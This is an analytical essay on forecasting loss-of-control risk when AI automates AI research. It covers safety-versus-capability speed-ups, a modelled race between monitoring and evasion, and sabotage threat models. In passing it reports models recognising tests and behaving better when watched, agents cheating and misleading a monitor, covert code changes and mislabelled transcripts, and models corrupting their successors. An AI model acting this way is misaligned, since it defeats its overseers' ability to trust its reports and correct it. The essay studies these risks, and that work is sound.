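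Secrecy is the main obstacle. A developer could give the detailed figures only to auditors or a government body, as Anthropic did with METR, but then everyone else would have to trust a summary. It could instead publish only two growth rates, one for algorithmic efficiency and one for research effort. Their ratio is r, and competitors couldn't learn from either rate how the company achieved it.

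## Whether safety work speeds up as much as dangerous capabilities

An estimator needs a pace multiplier for safety work as well as one for dangerous capabilities. The AI systems that help a company write training code can also help it test models, find security holes and investigate why a model misbehaves. If that work speeds up too, research automation might leave the risk unchanged or lower it.

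The question can be put in terms of the gap G(t) mentioned at the start:

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)

In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Mikołaj and Krzysztof Sienicki define a gap, G(t), between the AI capabilities that could cause serious harm and the combined ability of developers, governments and technical safeguards to evaluate, monitor, limit and interrupt AI systems. The gap widens whenever the capabilities grow faster than the ability to control them. Nobody can calculate G(t) without an agreed scale, and its direction doesn't settle whether people are safe, because a widening gap may still leave a comfortable margin and a constant one may already be too wide. They call recursive improvement a possible "risk amplifier" but don't assume its net effect, because it could also improve evaluation and defence.

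### When both sides speed up equally

Suppose, with invented numbers, that without AI help a developer would need 20 months to build a monitor that reliably catches sabotage by its models, and that a model able to evade the developer's current monitors would arrive after 24 months.

| Speed-up of capabilities | Speed-up of safety work | New monitor ready | Evasive model arrives | Monitor's lead |
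|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Month 20 | Month 24 | 4 months |
| 2 | 2 | Month 10 | Month 12 | 2 months |
| 2 | 1.5 | Month 13.3 | Month 12 | 1.3 months too late |
| 2 | 3 | Month 6.7 | Month 12 | 5.3 months |

If safety work and dangerous capabilities speed up equally, they arrive in the same order but with less time between them. Suppose engineers would finish a monitor four months before the capability it guards against arrives, and a board or regulator needs three months to approve it. At the normal pace, the monitor can come into use with a month to spare. If research runs twice as fast but approval still takes three months, the gap shrinks to two months and the monitor comes into use a month late.

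Sienicki and Sienicki call this kind of mismatch control lag, which is close to what Clymer and colleagues call adaptation lag. Control lag does not always cause harm, because existing restrictions may cover the change and a developer can postpone deployment.

Safety work doesn't have to speed up as much as capabilities. In the example, it needs to go only 1.67 times as fast for the monitor to be ready first. Equal speed-ups could lower some risks. If a thief might steal the present model in any given month, getting better security sooner leaves fewer months in which that could happen.

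Some advances also contribute to both safety and dangerous capabilities. For example, *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) notes that AI that finds software vulnerabilities helps both attackers and defenders. The paper says one of the main things research automation could change is the order in which offensive and defensive capabilities arrive. It also suggests that safety may be harder to accelerate because it is harder to measure.

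### The case that capabilities gain more

The position paper *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* (Lermen, 2026) makes an argument for that suspicion. Capability research often produces a clear score, so an automated researcher can try a change, check the score and keep what works. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software, the best publicly reported model solved about 20% of the problems when the test appeared in 2024. By early 2026, several models solved more than 85%. Alignment researchers have few such scores, because honesty and willingness to accept correction are hard to define, let alone grade. Lermen grants that some areas of alignment research have benchmarks, including interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model.

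A good alignment score may be misleading. In tests of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the model mentioned that it was being tested in about 1% of transcripts, but probes of its internal activity found signs that it was aware of this in 29%. When researchers suppressed the internal signal, misaligned behaviour increased modestly, so at least part of the model's good behaviour seems to have depended on recognising the test. This problem affects capability tests less, because a model can't fake the ability to repair a program.

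Lermen's other main argument is that AI agents can produce far more text than people can read. If 10,000 agents each produce 1,000 tokens (short pieces of text) per second, they produce roughly a trillion a day. A thousand full-time readers get through about 100 million words a day, ten thousand times less. If computing power keeps growing about 3.3-fold a year, the ratio reaches a million to one by September 2030. People also stop checking a process that usually works.

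A thousand tokens per second is fast for a leading model, but at a tenth of that speed the agents would still produce text a thousand times faster than the readers could read it. People may still be able to supervise the agents, because supervisors don't have to read everything. If 2% of research runs involved cheating, a random sample of 200 would include at least one such run 98% of the time, although the reviewer would still have to recognise it. But if a model sabotaged one run in a million, the sample would almost certainly miss it. Sampling can therefore deal with frequent faults, but a loss-of-control estimate also has to account for rare and deliberate ones.

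That leaves AI supervisors, which would summarise the work for people or flag suspicious parts of it. Lermen points out that a trustworthy AI supervisor is itself one of the goals of alignment research. Many current proposals also rely on monitoring models' written reasoning, but an automated researcher looking for efficiency might adopt designs that reason in a form people can't read.

His contrast between the two kinds of research is too sharp. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), AI researchers must manage ambiguous goals and often wait a long time to learn whether an algorithmic change improved a model. Some safety work gets quick and reliable feedback, such as when a security team checks whether a patch stops an attack. Both fields include work that is easy to check and work that isn't, and that difference matters more than the one between the fields.

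Lermen also doesn't measure how much AI has sped up either field. His simple growth equation, in which AI research ability grows at a rate proportional to its current level, has no term for safety. It gives a constant doubling time, the borderline case of r = 1, and he acknowledges that it assumes there are no bottlenecks. His evidence makes a lower multiplier for safety work plausible but doesn't show how much lower.

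The safety multiplier also depends on how companies divide their computing power, so a multiplier measured today would partly reflect the current split. In the model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), developers divide computing power among serving customers, capability research and safety research. They start from the same split as in *Agreements Have a Clock*, with 50% for capabilities and 5% for safety. Quadrupling the computing power for capability research only doubles its pace. If safety research followed the same square-root rule, moving five percentage points from capabilities to safety would slow capability research by about 5% and speed up safety research by about 41%.

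### The case that safety work gains too

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) considered whether models could help alignment researchers as much as they were already helping to develop new models. A month earlier, Anthropic had reported that AI agents outperformed human researchers on one open problem, training a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision. In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner ran a broader test in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (2026), giving agents ten known failures to fix, including sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief), deception, and compliance with disguised harmful requests.

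For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research and the other agents' results, proposed a training method, and wrote a short paper on it before seeing any result. Once an AI monitor approved the code, the agent trained a small open model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program scored the model on three to five benchmarks and checked its general abilities. The score was the fraction of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result that the method closed.

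The best methods closed between 26% (sycophancy) and 96% (reward hacking) of the gap, and closed 82% for deception. All ten also improved a benchmark that the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. In open-ended conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, the retrained models did better on almost every type of failure.

Anthropic's summary is that these fixes work without degrading capabilities, which is a little generous. Scores on a test of following precise instructions fell for all ten winning methods, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. The methods still passed the capability check because the drops were within the margin of error, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the check can rule out a collapse but not a moderate loss.

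They also asked 28 people with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety for ideas on seven of the failures. The participants had up to eight hours each and submitted 30 ideas. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. According to Anthropic's summary, the AI closed 85% of the gap on deception, and people closed 20%.

Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. The human participants submitted one proposal and couldn't revise it after seeing results, whereas the agents learned from every attempt. The AI figure is also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, so luck inflates it. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero, which leaves little to compare. The participants also may not have been the strongest alignment researchers.

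A fairer trial would let people run experiments for the same 48 hours, with the same chips. For now, the study shows that agents can search cheaply through many training methods. They cost about $4 an hour to run, not counting the chips, while the human researchers received $150 an hour. These figures can't be converted into an estimate of how much alignment research as a whole speeds up.

The agents also needed a monitor, which found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, an agent re-ran an unchanged method, hoping for a better score by chance, but in eight the agent tried to mislead the reviewer. None of the 39 became a reported result. That is reassuring about these agents, which weren't trying hard to avoid detection, but much less reassuring about a more capable agent that was trying hard.

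In a smaller experiment, which is the most relevant to a company building successive models, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours producing training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8. Its best attempt reached an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the released model after Anthropic's full alignment training. The early version had already received some alignment training, and the score covered only the ten chosen failures.

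This study and Lermen's paper disagree less than their titles suggest. Chen and colleagues deliberately chose failures that already had benchmarks, and agents did well because the work was easy to score. They warn that unknown failures have no benchmark to improve against, and that some failures may appear only when an agent works for days. Experiments on those failures would take much longer, and alignment might improve more slowly than capability, "where feedback is easier to obtain".

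### Modelling the race between monitoring and evasion

If AI does much of the safety work, how much that work speeds up depends partly on whether the AI cooperates. In a 2026 model for EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, David Johnston divides the labour of AI systems that build more AI into a cooperative pool and an uncooperative one, which starts at 5% of the total. Uncooperative work makes later systems harder to oversee and correct, and tends to make them uncooperative too.

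The model has four main processes:

1. Both pools reproduce themselves. In the central case they do so equally well.
2. About 6% of cooperative work accidentally produces uncooperative AI, which the model calls leakage.
3. People and cooperative AI build monitors and fix the misbehaviour they find. At the start they have detected half of it and fixed 28%.
4. Evasion grows as well. Uncooperative AI works on avoiding detection, and AI systems become harder to monitor simply by becoming larger and more complex.

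In the central case, the uncooperative share rises to about 25% and stays there. For every 100 units of AI labour at that point, the 75 cooperative units produce 4.7 uncooperative ones and the 25 uncooperative units produce another 25. Detection has weakened, so developers fix only about 19% of these 29.7 units, which leaves 24. Some fixes discard work instead of redirecting it, so total output is 96 units, and 24 out of 96 is again 25%.

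EleutherAI treats any share above 10% as high risk, but acknowledges that this threshold is somewhat arbitrary. The share stayed below 10% in 35% of many model runs with different plausible inputs. The table lists changes that would each be enough to bring the central case down to 10%.

| What changes | Change needed |
|---|---|
| Leakage | Falls to about half the estimate |
| Reproduction of uncooperative work | Becomes about 30% less effective |
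| Monitoring | Becomes about three times as productive |
| Rate of fixing known problems | Rises about sixfold |

Faster fixing alone can't reduce the share much below 8%, because developers can only fix problems they have found. Better monitoring seems to be the more efficient investment, at least in the model.

The input ranges are rough judgements, so the 35% isn't a forecast. The result is also extremely sensitive to small changes. If uncooperative work reproduced itself about 4% more effectively than cooperative work, the plateau would disappear and the uncooperative pool would take over completely. The share could also be much lower, because the model counts all present misbehaviour as able to spread itself, and most of it can't today. If only a tenth of it could, the share would settle around 1.5%.

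### Research automation as the model's clock

In this model, time advances with the growth of AI labour instead of with the calendar. One step is the time AI labour takes to grow about 2.7-fold, whether that is six months or six weeks. Faster research multiplies the growth of the monitoring and evasion pools by the same factor, so the factor cancels. A fast takeoff and a slow one therefore pass through the same sequence of uncooperative shares, only at different speeds.

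Automation still changes the outcome, because growing AI labour reduces the human share and brings new ways for systems to fail. But the model has no pace multiplier or takeoff term, so estimating the risk for a particular year requires a separate estimate of the pace.

The cancellation, which makes the path independent of speed, also assumes that fixes speed up exactly as much as research does. Lermen disputes this. EleutherAI estimates the fixing rate by dividing the time AI labour takes to double, about five months, by the time developers take to halve a known kind of misbehaviour, about four months. The four-month figure comes from Anthropic's published safety tests and is in calendar time. If AI labour began doubling every two and a half months while fixes took as long as before, the fixing rate would fall by half. In the model's equations, that is enough to turn the 25% plateau into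 a complete takeover.

The model's starting point, that AI makes human developers about 20% faster, may also be out of date. On the model's central path, AI labour equals human labour after roughly a year. If AI caused most of the doubling in pace that METR measured at Anthropic, the company is already close to that point.

### An early-warning system

EleutherAI's larger aim is a system that warns people before they lose control. In the model, comparing detected misbehaviour with today's level is already somewhat informative. If misbehaviour is at or below today's level when AI labour equals human labour, the chance of staying under the 10% line rises from 35% to 60%. If it is above, the chance falls to 29%. When AI labour is five times human labour, the corresponding chances are 79% and 22%, respectively.

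A clean record still can't prove safety. Every good path in the simulations had a bad counterpart whose rate of detected misbehaviour stayed within two percentage points of its own. EleutherAI therefore proposes running new tests on old models. A newer test usually finds more misbehaviour in the same model, a pattern that appears in Anthropic's own documents. When further tests stop finding much more, researchers can estimate how much the original test missed. In its illustrated introduction, *When AI builds AI, will we maintain control?*, EleutherAI asks developers to preserve old models, test software and records of how they used the models, so that researchers can still run such tests.

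The linked proposal describes three zones. In the green zone, uncooperative work is rare and measurements are reliable. The orange zone is a buffer where the risk is still low but developers must act to get back to green. In the red zone, the measurements are failing or the risk is too high. The system is meant to keep development in a good state that people have established by other means, and it may give false readings in the red zone. That limit is sensible, but it leaves open the hardest question, which is whether the starting point is good.

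The buffer works only if developers can detect a drift and respond before it crosses the orange zone. If AI labour doubles in half the time, the same drift takes half as long, so testing and response both have to be twice as fast. EleutherAI suggests using older, better-understood AI systems for AI development instead of the newest ones, which would help even without faster testing.

### Putting the safety speed-up into an estimate

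An estimator could use two multipliers, add a lag, or change the term for safeguard failure. The worked example shows how these options differ. In that example, doubling the pace raised the chance that, after a year, models could defeat the developer's controls from 0.12 to 0.50. The calculation implicitly assumed that the controls also improved twice as fast.

To separate the two, suppose that without AI help capabilities gain one point a month and controls gain half a point. The gap then widens by half a point a month and reaches 12 points after 24 months, when the worked example put the chance at one half. With a multiplier m_C for capabilities and m_S for safety work, the gap after one year is

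Gap = 12 × m_C − 6 × m_S

Multiplying the resulting chance by 0.01, as before, gives the risk.

| m_C | m_S | Gap after a year | Chance of defeating controls | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 0.12 | 0.0012 |
| 2 | 1 | 18 | 0.88 | 0.0088 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 15 | 0.73 | 0.0073 |
| 2 | 2 | 12 | 0.50 | 0.0050 |
| 2 | 3 | 6 | 0.12 | 0.0012 |

If capabilities advance twice as fast, safety work has to advance three times as fast to keep the risk where it was, because controls had been improving at only half the rate of capabilities. If both had been improving at the same rate, speeding them up equally would have kept the gap between them constant.

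The calculation should also include delays in putting controls into use. Suppose safety work and dangerous capabilities both advance twice as fast, but a new approval process delays each improvement in the controls by three months. At the end of the year the developer is relying on controls from month nine, the gap is 15 points instead of 12, and the chance is 0.73. At the normal pace, the same delay would raise the chance only from 0.12 to 0.18. Approval procedures that added little risk before can therefore add much more, and hiring more alignment researchers won't shorten them.

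Changing the safeguard term directly is cruder, but it suits effects that have little to do with the pace of safety research, such as reviewers growing complacent or agents tampering with tests. It also suits a takeoff branch, where nobody can credibly extrapolate either multiplier. An estimate that already widens the gap to reflect slow safety work shouldn't also raise the chance of safeguard failure for the same reason, since that would count the effect twice.

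A one-year risk estimate for a single developer is best made with separate speedup multipliers for capabilities and safety work, plus a lag for putting existing safeguards to use. The capability multiplier can at least be based on measurements. The safety multiplier could reasonably range from one up to the capability multiplier, with security patches and fixes for known failures near the top and problems that nobody can yet score near the bottom. Assuming by default that the two multipliers are equal would be too optimistic on present evidence. Over a single month, the lag deserves more attention than either multiplier.

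The range could narrow if developers regularly published how long they take to halve the rate of each known kind of misbehaviour. If that time falls as fast as research speeds up, using the same multiplier for safety work and dangerous capabilities is defensible for the failures the tests cover.

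## Whether the danger is really indirect

The pace multiplier and the takeoff term both treat research skill as dangerous almost entirely because it makes hacking, deception and other abilities arrive sooner. But a model that does AI research works inside the developer's organization, where it could do damage directly. Its research skill may also be largely the same as its skill at software, hacking and long tasks, in which case an estimate that covers those already counts part of it.

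### What a model can reach while it does research

Most customers give a model a question or a piece of their own code, but a developer may also use its model to write the next model's training code, produce its training examples, and run the tests used to decide whether it is safe to use. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff use Mythos 5 and the unreleased Model 2 "heavily" for coding, agentic work and data generation.

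A misaligned model doing AI research already has access through its ordinary work. It could deliberately do safety research badly, or pass on faults to its successor that people notice only after they depend on it. In simulations published by Anthropic, leading models covertly changed code and mislabelled transcripts in ways that affected later outcomes. These contrived scenarios show that such behaviour is possible, but not how often it would happen in real work.

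Clymer and colleagues separate process risks, such as sabotage, from the risks of speed. Sabotage risk can rise while the risks of speed fall, since their examples of research sabotage include bugs that delay progress.

| | Sabotage through research work | Faster arrival of other capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model have to misbehave? | Yes | No |
| What the risk belongs to | A particular model and its access | A developer and its sequence of models |
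| Effect over one month | Possible from the first day of use | Very small |
| Most useful evidence | Alignment tests, monitoring, limits on access | Pace of progress, labour uplift |
| Place in the estimate | Capability, propensity and safeguards | Pace multiplier or takeoff term |

The one-month row changes an earlier result. Over a short horizon, the multiplier and the takeoff term give almost no weight to research skill, which is right for its effect on speed. But a model can tamper with its successor within the month and cause harm that may appear much later, so an estimator who counts only harm within the month will miss it. As with a takeoff, it is better to count sabotage that starts within the period and to state how far ahead the estimate follows its effects.

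### Sabotage as a separate threat

Anthropic at first used research skill as the signal for this danger. Before February 2026, its policy required the company to identify the most pressing misalignment risks and explain how it had reduced them once a model could fully automate entry-level AI research, its first research threshold. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) practiced this in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*. They judged that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that models deployed in summer 2025 would act on their own in ways that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. Anthropic (2025) explained in the full document that Claude Opus 4 had not crossed the threshold, so no decision under the policy depended on the result.

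By February 2026 the signal had become hard to read, and Anthropic admitted that it took more subjective judgement than it liked to rule out a model having crossed the research threshold. It had already promised to write a sabotage report for every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold. Anthropic then published its *Sabotage Risk Report* for Opus 4.6, and METR (2026) reviewed two successive drafts. Two weeks after publishing the report, Anthropic rewrote its policy. The new version gave sabotage its own row, and sabotage became the first of two "autonomy" threat models in Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026).

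The two ratings diverged in April, when Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) assessed Claude Mythos Preview. According to *Autonomy Threat Models*, a third-party summary, Anthropic concluded that the sabotage threat applied to this model, and that the risk was very low but higher than for earlier models. It concluded that the automated-research threat did not apply, though with less confidence than for any previous model. It makes sense that the sabotage threat applied first, because sabotage requires extensive access and moderate skill at acting alone and concealing it, whereas the research threshold requires replacing the whole research staff or doubling the pace of research. A multiplier that is still close to one therefore doesn't show that AI research work is safe.

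In its August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic judged catastrophic harm from customers' use of its models unlikely compared with harm from its own internal use. Its first claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to undermine oversight without anyone noticing. If that claim is wrong, a clean record of behaviour is much weaker evidence about propensity. Anthropic lists this among the assessment's limitations, along with the possibility that models recognise tests more often than it believes. The report also includes Claude's review of the assessment, which may well be useful but can't settle whether Claude is trustworthy.

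Sabotage and automated research have separate rows, but the evidence for them overlaps. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), a developer past the research threshold should take the sabotage precautions again, "to a greater degree". These include limiting what each model can reach, reviewing code and monitoring internal use. Anthropic must also cover certain unreleased models in its risk reports, including at least any that it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. Requiring the same precautions twice does no harm, because a company only has to carry them out once. But an estimator who gave each row a probability and added the two would double-count the risk that a model corrupts its successor.

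### How far scores move together

The second challenge is that a separate research entry may add little. AI research and skilled hacking both require writing software, finding faults in it and keeping a long task on course. If one general ability drives all of these skills, a model that scores high on hacking will usually score high on research too.

The best evidence comes from the Epoch Capabilities Index, the combined benchmark scale that METR used, in Anthropic's version, to measure the pace of progress. Epoch AI fits a curve to each benchmark that shows the score to expect from a model at a given level of the index. This works only if models that are good at one benchmark tend to be good at the others, and they do. Epoch AI compared benchmarks in pairs and found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean that two benchmarks put the models in exactly the same order. The median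 was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same field and 0.68 for benchmarks in different fields. (One paragraph of Epoch's write-up has these two figures the other way round, but its summary gives the more plausible order.)

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes a second test, a principal component analysis of the data behind the index, which then covered 39 benchmarks. This method finds the weighted sums of scores that account for most of the variation between models. The first sum accounted for about half of it. Its main weights were all positive and fairly similar, from 0.19 for the hardest mathematics problems to 0.30 for a set of graduate-level science questions, so it behaves like a measure of general capability.

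These results probably overstate how closely the abilities are linked. Epoch warns that newer models are better at nearly everything, so two skills can rise together over several years without depending on each other. One of its series runs from a 2019 model to a late 2025 one, and models that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test. Some pairs of benchmarks had as few as five models in common. In the second analysis, Epoch filled in missing scores from those of similar models, which tends to make the data look simpler than it is. None of this work tested sabotage or deception.

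### Where they come apart

Epoch found one weak pattern beyond general ability, and it was only borderline significant. Models that scored high on it were good at agentic tasks, such as operating a computer, and relatively bad at vision and difficult mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all Anthropic's. Epoch interprets this as a sign that Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding and that the effort did not carry over to advanced mathematics.

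Other researchers disagree about how many abilities underlie language models' results. *ADELE technical blog* contrasts two 2023 studies, one that found three factors (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling) and one that found a single factor.

For a forecast, the reason scores move together matters more than the number of factors. Epoch describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" one, a single ability governs performance on unrelated tasks, so a developer that improves it improves everything. In the "contingent" one, the abilities are separate, and they rise together because developers pay to improve all of them. Benchmark results look much the same in both. But if a developer automated research and used the gains only to improve research, hacking and persuasion could fall behind in a contingent world, whereas they would also improve in a deep one. Epoch's pattern is slight evidence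 for the contingent world, as is the amount of specialised training data that developers buy. Paleka's expectation that companies will neglect other skills for a year or two depends on something like the contingent world.

*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that models do not become more dangerous evenly across fields. Their hacking ability has advanced fastest because hacking happens entirely on computers and rewards skills that are easy to check. Biology has physical obstacles. In one study, non-experts using a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol, compared with people who had only the internet. But in a laboratory trial with 153 participants and mid-2025 models, AI had no significant effect on whether people completed the work. The same general ability can therefore raise test scores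 in two fields by similar amounts while raising the risks by very different amounts.

For loss of control, the overlap between research and hacking is probably the largest and most important. Knowledge of weapons seems more separate, judging by the scores that Huang and colleagues collected.

### Counting each fact once

Each treatment offers its own way of counting a fact twice.

| Treatment | How one fact gets in twice | How to avoid it |
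|---|---|---|
| List | Better coding raises the entries for hacking, long tasks and research | Count only what the research score adds to the others |
| Multiplier | Heavy use of AI raises the pace, and the estimator also raises safeguard failure because everything is faster | Give safeguards only the effects that would remain at the old pace |
| Takeoff term | The takeoff branch allows for corrupted successors, and a sabotage term covers them again | Add the sabotage term only to the branch without takeoff |

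The worked example shows how much correlation can matter. The chance that at least one of the four routes works is 0.69 if they are independent, but 0.4 if they all depend on one ability, so that the weaker ones work only when hacking does. Adding research skill raises the first figure to 0.88 and the second to 0.6. Real capabilities lie somewhere between these extremes.

One remedy is to treat direct use and acceleration separately, as Clymer and colleagues do with two thresholds. At the first, heavy automation of research, they want developers to understand how their systems are trained and tested, and to detect agents that misuse computing power. At the second, rapid improvement, they want prompt disclosure to governments and security against theft.

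In an estimate, the split can take this form:

Risk = S + (1 − S) × A

S is the chance that sabotage by models doing research leads to loss of control. A is the chance that later models cause loss of control in some other way, given that sabotage does not. A successor corrupted by its predecessor belongs in S. If the estimator has already raised the propensity figure in A to account for such corruption, she has to remove that increase. This remedy suits a developer that already relies on AI for much of its research, but nobody has a good way to measure S, and the most useful evidence is inside the companies.

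Another remedy is to condition one term on the other, counting only what we learn from the research score beyond what we already know from the rest. A correlation of 0.73 implies that one benchmark accounts for about half of the variation in another (0.73² is 0.53), and some of the remaining half is noise. Suppose, with invented numbers, that models at a given general level usually score 50% on a research test and a new model scores 60%, so that only the extra ten points are new information. This method works well for assessing a finished model, but it needs results from many models, and few developers publish research scores.

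The last remedy is to let one general level drive every term. Call the level x. The chance that models can defeat the controls is p(x), as in the worked example, and the pace multiplier is m(x), so that

Growth of x per month = g × m(x)

Each test result now counts once, as evidence about x. A takeoff needs no separate term, because progress keeps accelerating if m(x) rises quickly enough as x grows. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which sets out the method behind Epoch's index, lists detecting sudden accelerations from automated research among its uses. The index can supply both the level and its rate of change without double counting, because they are different facts.

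This is the tidiest remedy, but it depends heavily on the scale. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares Epoch's index to IQ, where the step from 115 to 130 is not really the same size as the step from 85 to 100. So a doubling in points per year might not be a doubling in anything that matters for control. The estimator also needs a separate curve for each danger, since hacking and biology respond so differently. Propensity and access can't be derived from x at all, so sabotage still needs its own term.

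### What tests of research tasks still add

Even if general ability explains so much, the best reason to keep research tests is that the index describes work already finished. *Autonomy Threat Models* reports that Anthropic made this point about Mythos Preview. A steeper slope in benchmark scores reflects the research that went into a model, and the model's own contribution can only appear in the scores of later models. A research test can show in advance what will change the pace of progress.

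It may also pick up differences that the index misses. thezvi lists results from the August report on a test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers. Mythos Preview scored 54.8% and Mythos 5 scored 50.3%. Model 2 scored 62.8%, 12.5 points above Mythos 5, although it was only slightly more capable overall. Without margins of error, it is hard to know how much of that gap is real, and the drop from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5 suggests the test is fairly noisy.

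Tests of short, well-defined tasks are mostly no longer useful. According to the same third-party summary, Mythos Preview beat top human performance on every task in Anthropic's automated research set, yet only one of 18 staff surveyed thought it could replace an entry-level researcher. The staff saw gaps in handling ambiguous work, understanding priorities, research taste and checking results. These abilities are the most likely to limit the pace, and a general index built from well-defined questions provides little information about them.

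So a research score is worth collecting, but it should feed the forecast of m, and the access that comes with research work should be counted under S. To check whether the score improves the forecast, a developer could record how far each new model's research result falls above or below what the index predicts, then see whether better-than-expected results are followed by faster gains in the next generation. If they aren't after several generations, the index is enough on its own.
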